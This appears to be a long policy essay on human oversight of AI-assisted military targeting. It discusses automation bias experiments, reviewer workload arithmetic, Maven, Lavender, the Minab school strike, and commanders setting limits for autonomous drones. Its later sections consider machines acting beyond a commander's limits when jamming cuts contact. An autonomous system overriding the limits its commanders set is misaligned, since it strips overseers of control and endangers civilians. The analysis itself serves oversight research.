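In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias more directly, they looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants had 10 seconds and could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

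| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analyzed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high as the simple ones because they leave out rounds in which the AI's advice was right. The totals of 516 for cadets and 1,592 for civilians match the number of easier rounds in which participants should have received any AI advice, right or wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of the roughly 258 rounds where they received it, or 8 percent, and the civilians in 143 of roughly 796, or 18 percent. The published rates also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI, which makes little difference. The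 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too high for that. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds. If they had only been guessing, their first answer would have matched the advice half the time, leaving about 129 rounds in which they could have rejected it. The paper counts 229 rejections. For civilians, the same reasoning leaves about 398 possible rejections, but the paper counts 718. Participants who did better than guessing would have had even fewer chances to reject correct advice. The counts must therefore include many rounds in which the participant and the AI were both right and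 the participant sensibly kept the answer.

This also explains why the two groups look so similar. In both, participants kept their first answer in about 90 percent of the rounds with right advice. The advice was right in half the rounds, so this comes to about 45 percent of all rounds. The true rates of aversion may or may not be similar.

The figures for automation bias have a milder version of this problem, because wrong advice can't mislead someone whose first answer was wrong. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians got 52 percent. The cadets therefore probably had more right answers that wrong advice could change, so their real advantage may be larger than the published one.

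It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that West Point's training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were mostly men and volunteered for the study, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people became much more familiar with AI in between.

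The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The paper treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. A supplier that exaggerated its testing might mislead the cadets more easily than the civilians.

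The result may not carry over well to a real headquarters. Cadets are not experienced officers, and the task was to match shapes to a guide in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. The survey also did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the AI did not mention it, since participants always answered before the AI advised them.

Answering first may also have protected the participants, because they had to look at the aircraft before they knew what the AI would recommend. The officer in the earlier example sees the software's conclusion first. And half of the AI's advice was wrong, which an attentive participant could notice in the easier rounds. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people would be less careful with a system that had been right almost every day for months, so 8 percent may be too low an estimate for an officer using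 one.

### What reduces bias

The best-supported remedy is to make people judge the evidence for themselves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the system's output and verify it independently. For example, an officer might have to record what she sees in the video before the software shows her its label. Adding an explanation to the software's advice is less dependable, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Few studies of this kind have involved soldiers, so it is uncertain how well these findings apply to them.

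Better displays should help in cases like the *Vincennes*. Crowe recommended studying a way to show directly on the ship's large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests to make sure they were ready for combat. These are sensible responses to known mistakes, but we can't tell from one disaster whether they work.

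It is unclear whether more alerts help. After regulators examined nearly 1,000 Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. By April 2024, the regulators had opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate.

Training has a mixed record. Kahn argues that armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage these risks, because they can train and test their users and tell them how to use a system. After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added similar incidents to its training, and taught operators to question the system's identifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the courses had not become substantially longer, and that routine personnel moves still took people out of the job before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred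 in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He recommends longer hands-on training with hard cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system. His evidence is long experience with one weapon, not a controlled trial. A more convincing test would randomly assign some crews to the longer training and compare them with the rest in situations new to both groups.

It may also be too late to fix some problems once a weapon is in service. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittle or opaque systems are a design problem, not the operator's fault. It proposes a certification that would disclose design choices before the government awards a contract. The F-18 shootdown supports this, since commanders tried to add a human check but the system's automatic mode defeated it. But the Army and Navy have used similar technology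 differently, which suggests that armed forces still have important choices to make after they buy a system.

Armed forces need to measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because a remedy for one can cause the other. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the most demanding form of human oversight as one in which people override wrong outputs and rely on right ones well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. A unit could test for this by adding recommendations with known answers to its exercises, including some that are correct, some that are incorrect, and some with a hazard that the software has not flagged. The test needs correct recommendations because an officer who rejected everything would score perfectly on the incorrect ones.

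## What speed does to human approval

Even a reviewer who trusts her software exactly as much as it deserves needs time to find its mistakes. Her time depends on tempo, the rate at which people must make decisions. Targeting software raises the tempo by producing more proposals, which is partly why armed forces buy it.

### Minutes per decision

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift every day, for a total of 14,400 minutes. If software sends them 1,000 proposed targets a day, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If it sends 10,000, they can spend 86 seconds on each. In general, *R* reviewers who each work *H* minutes have *RH*/*N* minutes for each of *N* proposals.

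These averages overstate the time available for each proposal, because they don't account for meals, handovers or opening files. Proposals may also arrive unevenly. With two shifts, only ten reviewers are on duty at once. If half of the day's 1,000 proposals arrive within two hours, those reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each, compared with the daily average of 14.4.

Now suppose 5 percent of the proposals are wrong. The number of wrong proposals the team approves in a day depends on how many proposals it receives and what share of the wrong ones it catches.

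| Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals at 1,000 proposals a day | Wrong approvals at 10,000 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | 250 |
| 10% | 45 | 450 |

If the workload grows tenfold and the share of errors caught falls from 90 to 10 percent, the team goes from 5 wrong approvals a day to 450, even though the software is no less accurate. How steeply the share falls depends on the kind of check. Seeing that a supposed missile launcher is a school bus may take two seconds. Finding out whether a building that was a barracks ten years ago is still one can take hours, and even the most alert person can't do it in 86 seconds.

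The team could check some proposals properly instead of dividing its time evenly among them all. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the 20 reviewers can do 1,440 a day. Assuming that a proper check always exposes an error, the team would catch an average of 72 of the 500 errors if it chose proposals at random from the 10,000. If it instead chose the proposals closest to homes and schools, and 60 percent of the errors were among them, it would catch 300. But the other 8,560 proposals would go through unchecked, so whoever chose which proposals to check would affect more lives than any single reviewer.

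### Why reviews get shorter under the same rule

Suppose staff need three days to find and identify a target, and an officer then takes 15 minutes to approve it. Her review takes up about 0.3 percent of the total time, so hurrying her would save little. If software cuts the earlier work to one minute, the same review takes up 94 percent of the total. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that stay slow increasingly determine the total time, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

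A person must still approve every strike, but in a 12-hour shift the officer can complete 48 reviews, while the software can send her 720 proposals. Her commander could add reviewers, slow the software down, let a backlog build up or expect her to work faster. Training more reviewers takes months, and mobile targets escape while proposals wait for review. Unless the commander protects the time for each review, it will probably shrink without anyone ordering it.

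In principle, the time that software saves could go to the people who check its work. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI targeting program, used to hope for this. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion held about three months into the war, he said he was no longer sure, because the pressure to do more had become so intense.

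Project Maven began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for objects of interest. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines about 170 sources of information, according to Shanahan, and supports the whole process from detection to strike. In a March 2026 video that KTVZ describes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed how the system moves potential targets into a workflow for commanders. People previously did this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. That was slow, but each transfer gave someone a chance to notice that something looked wrong.

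The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that it let about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues repeat this claim from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco and add that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

If 20 people produce what 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth of the human working time. In one 12-hour shift, 2,000 people could spend a combined 24 hours on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people could spend 14.4 minutes on each. Much of the lost time was probably clerical, and losing that part does not matter. But the comparison is mainly about output, and the corps developed its methods in exercises, while the older cell was fighting a war. Matching the older cell's performance therefore does not establish that 20 people would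 notice as many unusual problems as 2,000 did.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test how AI affects planning. Crews produced courses of action for simulated battle problems, such as which aircraft to send against a threat. Some crews worked with AI software and others without it.

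In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described a comparison in which an AI generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human crew took about 16 minutes to write three. The AI produced roughly 400 times as many plans per minute, but Claude said that not all of them were viable and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

The Air Force reported better results from a later round. The best software produced viable and tactically valid plans 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for crews without AI. Those crews took about 19 minutes, and the AI's recommendations came up to 90 percent faster.

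These results are good evidence that software can outperform crews at producing workable plans quickly. But the 97 percent figure is for the best product in the trial, so a buyer who chose another might do worse. A tactically valid plan can also be illegal or unwise, for example if it matches a suitable aircraft and weapon to a target that nobody should attack.

Checking the plans also takes time. If a crew spends two minutes on each of the AI's ten plans, it needs 20 minutes, longer than the human crew took to write three plans. To keep most of the speed advantage, the crew has to skim the plans or read only the first few. People who write a plan themselves learn why they rejected the alternatives. A crew that receives a finished plan has to work this out afterwards, and will seldom think that worth the effort when 97 plans in 100 are sound.

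### Fear of a faster opponent

American thinking about tempo owes much to John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the OODA loop. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) notes that generations of US doctrine have taught that success often depends on completing this cycle faster and more accurately than the enemy. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, applied the same reasoning to Iran when he said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Newswav).

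Boyd's idea gives each side a reason to shorten its reviews, which creates what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two armies can each spend either 15 minutes or one minute on every approval. If one army takes 15 minutes, the other can gain an advantage by taking one, and if the first takes one minute, the other has to do the same to avoid falling behind. Both therefore choose one minute. Neither ends up faster than its opponent, and both make more mistakes than they would have with the longer reviews.

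Both armies would be better off if they agreed to go slowly, but neither could check that the other was doing so, because satellite images can show missile silos but not how long an officer takes to approve a decision. Fear can also start the race before anyone has a faster system, because an army that waits for proof that its rival has one may not get it until they are in battle. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the competitive argument to senators in the spring of 2026 and named targeting cycles among the uses of AI. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," he said, according to Lee (2026) in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*.

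The argument depends on whether faster approval would change the outcome. ARI criticizes how the Pentagon is adopting autonomy but accepts that faster decisions can bring a tactical advantage. A defender can't spend 15 minutes deciding whether to intercept an incoming missile, and a mobile launcher may drive away. But a building will still be there tomorrow, and an enemy usually gains little if its attacker spends another hour confirming who is inside. A military that approves strikes on fixed buildings as quickly as it approves missile intercepts accepts more mistakes for little advantage.

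Iran wasn't trying to win a race of this kind against the United States. Shanahan said that it gave up the conventional fight at the start and relied on large numbers of cheap drones, which as far as he could tell did not use AI. He saw a source of pressure inside the American command. In every conflict, he said, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks, and software that can always supply them makes the request easier to meet. He questioned the pride in hitting 1,000 targets a day when ten well-chosen ones might be enough.

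### Gaza: seconds or thresholds

Israel's military has used at least two AI systems to help select targets in Gaza: the Gospel, which suggests buildings, and Lavender, which covers people suspected of belonging to armed groups. Under its stated policy, these systems are only tools for intelligence analysts, who must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own additional restrictions. The military denies using an AI system to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

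In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published a very different account in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers, who said they had been directly involved, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that the main check was often only whether the person was male. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong.

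Kahn and colleagues later concluded that the reporting about seconds was "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin in The Washington Post. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. They say this in a brief note to a study on another subject, so it is a reason for caution about the earlier reporting but does not refute it.

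Both explanations can be true. Suppose a strict threshold gives reviewers 5,000 names and a looser one gives them 30,000. Commanders who loosen the threshold cut the time for each name to a sixth, unless they add staff. They also make careful review less useful, because an officer who confirms that a name meets a low threshold will approve it even if the evidence is weak. If the threshold was the main problem, longer reviews would have prevented few of the mistakes, and the commanders who set the threshold bear more of the responsibility.

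The size of the list does not by itself explain reviews of 20 seconds. At that pace, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, less than a day for the 20 reviewers in the earlier example. At 14.4 minutes each, the same names would take them 37 days. That is a long delay in a war, but a large intelligence service could shorten it by assigning more people. If the reports are right, someone chose speed over a more thorough review that was feasible.

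The error rate of about 10 percent reported for Lavender does not measure how often strikes killed the wrong people. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned it as the rate for strikes in Gaza that used AI targeting, but the original report was about the people Lavender marked. Some of them may never have been attacked, and a strike on a correctly identified militant can still kill the neighbors.

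### Iran: 13,000 targets

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In May, Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. The statement described this as a fundamental shift from Iraq and Afghanistan, where doing more had meant adding more people.

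Stanley said that the systems compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, later in the same statement, that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different parts of the work, but he did not define where either period began or ended. If software processed the data in seconds and an officer then took an hour to review it, both claims could be true. If the seconds included the officer's approval, there was hardly any review. Stanley runs the office that supplies these systems and was asking Congress to support their expansion.

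Feldstein put the campaign at 13,000 strikes in about 38 days, or about 342 a day. He estimated that at 1,000 strikes a day, people had about 70 seconds for each decision if they made them one after another. Dividing a full 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds. But a large headquarters has many reviewers working at once, and it can approve targets weeks before it attacks them. At 342 targets a day, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example would have 42 minutes for each. The public does not know how many people reviewed targets or how long they took, so it cannot judge from the pace of the strikes whether the reviews were adequate.

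Shanahan said that a three-star commander usually decides whether to strike, and that the whole process can take less than ten minutes for a target that appears during the fighting. He was sure that any American targeting team would expect a person to check each target, but he warned that pressure to produce more targets could turn approval into a rubber stamp. Cooper promised that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", but that promise does not cover how much time they get to decide.

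Congress knew little more than the public. In March, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they had no clear picture of how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the military paired Maven with Anthropic's Claude to plan attacks. Feldstein said the error rate in Iran was either classified or unmeasured. He and Shanahan wanted the military to measure performance afterwards, and Shanahan wanted it to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together.

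Such a review needs records that may not exist. Tech Policy Press reports that when journalists and others pressed the Pentagon about civilian deaths in AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If investigators cannot tell whether software proposed a target, they cannot find out whether anyone had time to question the proposal.

### The school in Minab

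On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Earlier reports gave a total of at least 175.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Just Security describes video of an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated the video. Experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to use the missile. US officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military investigation had found US forces responsible.

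According to The New York Times (2026), the investigators found that the school building had once belonged to the base. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. Several news organizations reported much the same from their own sources. The Pentagon had not published the investigation by 13 July, when lawmakers demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

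Reports from July about the reason for the mistake are less certain because they rest on CNN's anonymous sources. Three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence and that senior officials bypassed the alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources said that commanders did this out of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists much at the start of the war, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

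Nobody has publicly shown that AI selected the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who built the target lists. Shanahan also doubted that AI was the root cause, but he called this an instinct and said he had few facts. He thought that the school was already in a database as a military target and that people had failed to notice that the site had changed. Maven may have passed the old entry to the officers who approved it, but this is also unproven.

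If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it to save time. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, and better training in when to distrust a machine would not have helped much. The commanders needed to accept a delay. For example, if rechecking an old entry takes 30 minutes and a list has 1,000 of them, the 20 reviewers would each need 25 hours, or just over two days of 12-hour shifts. The United States chose when to start the war, and its analysts could have done the work in the years before. There may have been military reasons not to wait, such as keeping the attack secret or catching leaders in one place, but these reasons apply to some targets much more than to a naval base.

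More time alone would not have been enough, because an officer who spent an hour rereading the same database entry would still have seen a naval facility. Shanahan suggested that AI might in future compare such entries with other sources, such as commercial maps that clearly show a school. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they could have gone wrong independently. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, describes a firefight in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He authorized his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

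Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the US military had clearly not taken all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The later reports of ignored warnings, if accurate, support that conclusion. It is hard for a commander to argue that there was no time for a check that the software had repeatedly recommended. The Pentagon may also have missed a chance to learn more. KEYT reported that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third and most thorough phase of its damage assessment, which the agency almost always carries out.

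### The hearing of September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, discussed military AI on 16 September. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They argued that people have less time to intervene as AI does more to identify and recommend targets. Their concern therefore covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

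The arithmetic supports this argument, but the witnesses at the hearing were poorly placed to establish what had happened in Iran. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold the information on how long reviewers had and how many proposals they rejected.

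### Would a few seconds of approval count?

David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is hard to apply when a person approves a strike after a few seconds, with no information besides the AI's output, because the AI formally supports a decision that it has in practice already made. The official definitions differ widely in how they treat such a case.

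| Standard | Would a few seconds' approval comply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Possibly | It sets no minimum time, and it may not cover targeting software outside a weapon |
| US Air Force guidance on tolerance for error | Only if errors are rare or would do little harm | Reviewers have to keep wrong strikes within the commander's tolerance |
| British policy | Probably not, unless earlier limits provide real control | Someone must have meaningful control at some stage |
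| NATO's principles | Yes, on paper | A person is responsible and can switch the system off, and "appropriate" judgment has no fixed meaning |
| France's dividing line | Yes | It excludes only weapons that can rewrite their own rules and act without command |
| UN experts' report of 2026 | It may not apply | The approval may take the system outside the report's description of an autonomous weapon |
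| China's rule on the final decision | Yes, formally | A commander decides and answers for the result |
| Russia's position | Yes, if the official knows how the weapon works | Each state chooses its own methods of control |
| Israel's stated policy | No | Analysts must examine each target independently |

The American position on how much time human approval requires varies most with the situation. A few seconds may be appropriate for approving a missile interception but would be much harder to defend for approving a strike on a house in a city. NATO's research definition of human control is stricter than its principles because it requires that people have enough time to influence the system.

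Israel's policy is among the strictest in the table. It requires an independent examination of whether a suspect is a lawful target, and a twenty-second check that he is male does not meet that requirement. If the officers who spoke to Abraham described common practice accurately, Israel was breaking its own rule. But outsiders can't inspect the reviews, so they can't tell whether Israel follows the policy.

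The law of war applies whichever definition a state prefers. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and what is feasible depends partly on time. A crew under missile attack can do very little in ten seconds, but a commander who chooses when to attack a fixed building can do much more. A deadline he set himself is a poor excuse for doing less, because accepting it would let an army reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

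Limiting how many proposals each reviewer receives would make more sense than setting a minimum review time. A minimum would be too long for missile defense, and elsewhere a bored officer could just wait it out. To set the limit, an army could run the same planted-error exercises that would measure automation bias, but at different speeds. If the 20 reviewers needed ten minutes for each proposal, their combined limit would be 1,440 a day, and a commander who wanted more strikes would first have to find more reviewers.

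## Command by limits set in advance

A cap on proposals protects the reviewers' time, but the army loses some of the speed it bought the software for. The main alternative is for people to settle a mission's purpose, its limits and the risk they accept before it starts. Machines would then act within those limits without waiting for approval. Armies have long commanded people this way, but it is less clear that the method works with machines.

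### Mission command

Soldiers call the method mission command. It grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, when reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Under the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a commander states the purpose of an operation, the key tasks and the situation it should produce, ideally in one short paragraph. Subordinates choose how to bring that situation about. In April 1864, for example, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the resources behind it. He left the plan to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman answered six days later with a plan that would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies.

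The commander also decides how much risk subordinates may take. Within those limits, subordinates have a duty to use their initiative. This includes departing from their orders when the orders no longer fit the situation and they can't reach the commander. The commander can delegate authority but stays responsible for everything subordinates do with it.

American doctrine distinguishes command from control. Command is one person's lawful authority over subordinates and the responsibility that comes with it. Control is regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent. Staffs do much of this by tracking units, passing on information and coordinating movements. A colonel who orders a battalion to take a bridge by dawn is exercising command. If she also tells each company by radio when to move, she is exercising a great deal of control.

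### Replacing control with command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to machines and proposes that armed forces replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command as their standard. It treats control as direct oversight by an operator who can step in. The paper argues that such control assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. It also depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, and every intervention takes time. The paper sees a paradox in buying autonomous machines and then restricting them so that a supervisor can keep up.

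A fictional mission illustrates the alternative. A wounded soldier needs immediate surgery, but enemy missiles keep aircraft away, so the commander sends the soldier to a field hospital on a driverless vehicle. Its software proposes three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and ranks concealment above speed. The vehicle must report if it becomes too exposed or if a change of route will add more than 5 percent to the journey time.

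Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 percent, so it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to message the commander, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is partway round, and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as competent initiative, and a human driver would have had much the same duty under American doctrine. Waiting in a radio dead zone could have killed the patient. But the 5 percent limit stopped working just when nobody could correct the machine. The vehicle is designed to have more freedom when it loses contact, which an enemy can cause by jamming. That may be tolerable in an ambulance, but in an armed machine it would let the enemy choose when the limits loosen. The commander never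 said what the vehicle should do if a report failed to arrive, and doing so could have prevented the gap.

The story supports Hepworth and colleagues' assessment of which principles of mission command a machine can meet. Robert Bunker had assessed the same question in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army. He answered no for mutual trust, yes for risk acceptance, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust but change all four mixed answers to yes, with two qualifications. Shared understanding means only that the machine has a working model of the mission, and its initiative has to stay within set bounds.

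These upgrades rest partly on a hypothetical vehicle, so they show what a suitable machine would do, not that anyone can build one. The paper's review of the research is less encouraging about understanding. It reports that existing studies measure how well people understand the machine, but that the machine's understanding has been neither measured nor defined.

### Writing the decision down beforehand

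Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, had introduced the term "advance control directive" for a design that leaves less to the machine. She modeled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would use the directive to authorize a machine's actions for a period when nobody can supervise it. The document would cover the conditions in which the machine may operate, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behavior the commander is responsible for.

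The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers and technical experts, using simulations that run at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defense that acts too fast to watch and speeding up an undersea patrol in which almost nothing happens. The commander and advisers would also have to plan for inaction, for example by deciding in advance whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat it passes.

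The medical precedent is discouraging, as Devitt concedes. Care directives have helped some patients, but much evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness seldom follows the course that patient and doctor discussed. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it cannot change its mind about what was agreed. Her reply addresses the machine's behavior but not changes in circumstances, which an opponent in war is trying to cause.

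In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University give a different reason for deciding early. By the time software asks a person to approve a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person few real options. Requiring approval at every intermediate step would be too slow, so they propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that govern every step.

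Their formal sketch treats a machine's behavior as a spectrum, *A*(*f*), where *f* is how quickly each part of it changes. Lasting objectives and policy limits are at the slow end, and reactions to local events are at the fast end. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission and the acceptable risk. Applying *W*(*f*) to *A*(*f*) gives *S*(*f*), what the machine actually does. They report no tests of the idea.

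A constraint gives stronger protection than a weight. Suppose the software scores a destroyed missile launcher at 60 points and deducts 50 for endangering a clinic. It will attack because the total is still positive, even if the commander thought the deduction would protect the clinic. A rule against any strike within 300 meters of the clinic applies however valuable the target is. Weights are better suited to trade-offs such as speed against fuel. With both weights and constraints, the people who turn the commander's intent into numbers gain some of her power, so she needs to see what the software may do under those numbers.

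### An order for twelve drones

Consider a commander defending a town against howitzers in a nearby valley. She has twelve armed drones that can search for targets by themselves, and the enemy often jams her radio. Her order might contain these settings.

| Part of the order | Setting |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the howitzers in the valley from shelling the town |
| Area | A box of 8 by 5 kilometers |
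| Target | One model of self-propelled howitzer |
| Time | 40 minutes from launch |
| Scale | No more than four strikes by the whole group |
| Abort | Break off if a drone loses its position fix, detects a civilian vehicle within 200 meters of the target, or receives a recall |
| Report | Send an image before each strike if the link works, and record every decision for later review |

The fixed area lets her staff look for hospitals and homes before launch. The time limit limits how out of date that check can become. A bus traveling at 40 kilometers an hour covers about 27 kilometers in 40 minutes, so one that was far outside the valley at launch may be parked beside a howitzer by the end. Under a six-minute limit, it could cover only 4 kilometers. The time should be counted from the last reconnaissance image, because if that image is 20 minutes old at launch, the last strike may rely on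 a picture an hour old.

Limiting the target to howitzers reduces the danger of poor judgment by the software, since civilians don't drive them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt summarizes, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as effective supervision and timely deactivation. The order doesn't target people as such, though the howitzers have crews. However, no one can supervise the weapon once jamming cuts the link.

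The cap on strikes matters most when the drones make the same mistake. All twelve drones run the same software, so if it mistakes a type of tractor for a howitzer, every drone may do so. A cap of four strikes would then limit the loss to four tractors instead of twelve. If errors were independent and each strike had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the cap would reduce the average number of wrong strikes from 0.6 to 0.2.

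If the commander and her advisers spend two hours preparing the order, that is 30 minutes for each permitted strike, far more than a hurried approval allows. But they spend that time on general rules, not on any particular howitzer. If the staff then reuse the order for 100 missions, the two hours come to 18 seconds for each of 400 strikes. A fast tempo can also shorten the planning, as it does approval.

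### A case the order leaves out

Ten minutes after launch, jamming cuts the link to the drones. In the valley, a friendly platoon captures three howitzers and starts driving them back to its own lines. The howitzers are the right model and inside the permitted area, the time limit has not expired, and no civilians are nearby. Nothing in the order prevents the drones from attacking, and the cap of four strikes allows them to hit all three howitzers and the soldiers driving them.

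A human pilot who knew the mission's purpose might realize that captured guns no longer threaten the town. The drones could do the same only if their software detected the unusual movement and connected it with that purpose. Designers could let the software act on the purpose, but it might then override the commander's limits too. Suppose two more howitzers are shelling the town from just outside the box. Destroying them would help protect the town, but the commander has ruled out strikes there, perhaps because she knows of a refugee camp. A human subordinate who couldn't contact her might reasonably strike them anyway. If the drones may do so too, she can no longer rely on the boundary to limit where they strike.

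One solution is to let the machine strike less than the order permits, but never more. The drones could then spare the captured guns if the software recognized that something was wrong, and they would not strike the guns outside the box. But the shelling would continue, and people in the town might die. An enemy could also learn which signs make the drones hold back, and imitate them. The rule works only where holding back is the safer choice. It would not have helped the evacuation vehicle, since stopping could have killed the patient.

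### What a machine can supply

Mission command "really is a management of trust," Ben Jensen of the Marine Corps University said in C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019). He asked whether moving choices from people to algorithms was fundamentally incompatible with mission command. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), which draws on interviews with 17 Australian Army officers, attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that a machine can't return a soldier's trust. Trusting a machine therefore mostly means judging it reliable, predictable and useful. People also forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. On one British exercise, a digital system showed some friendly units in the wrong places, and the staff eventually went back to paper maps.

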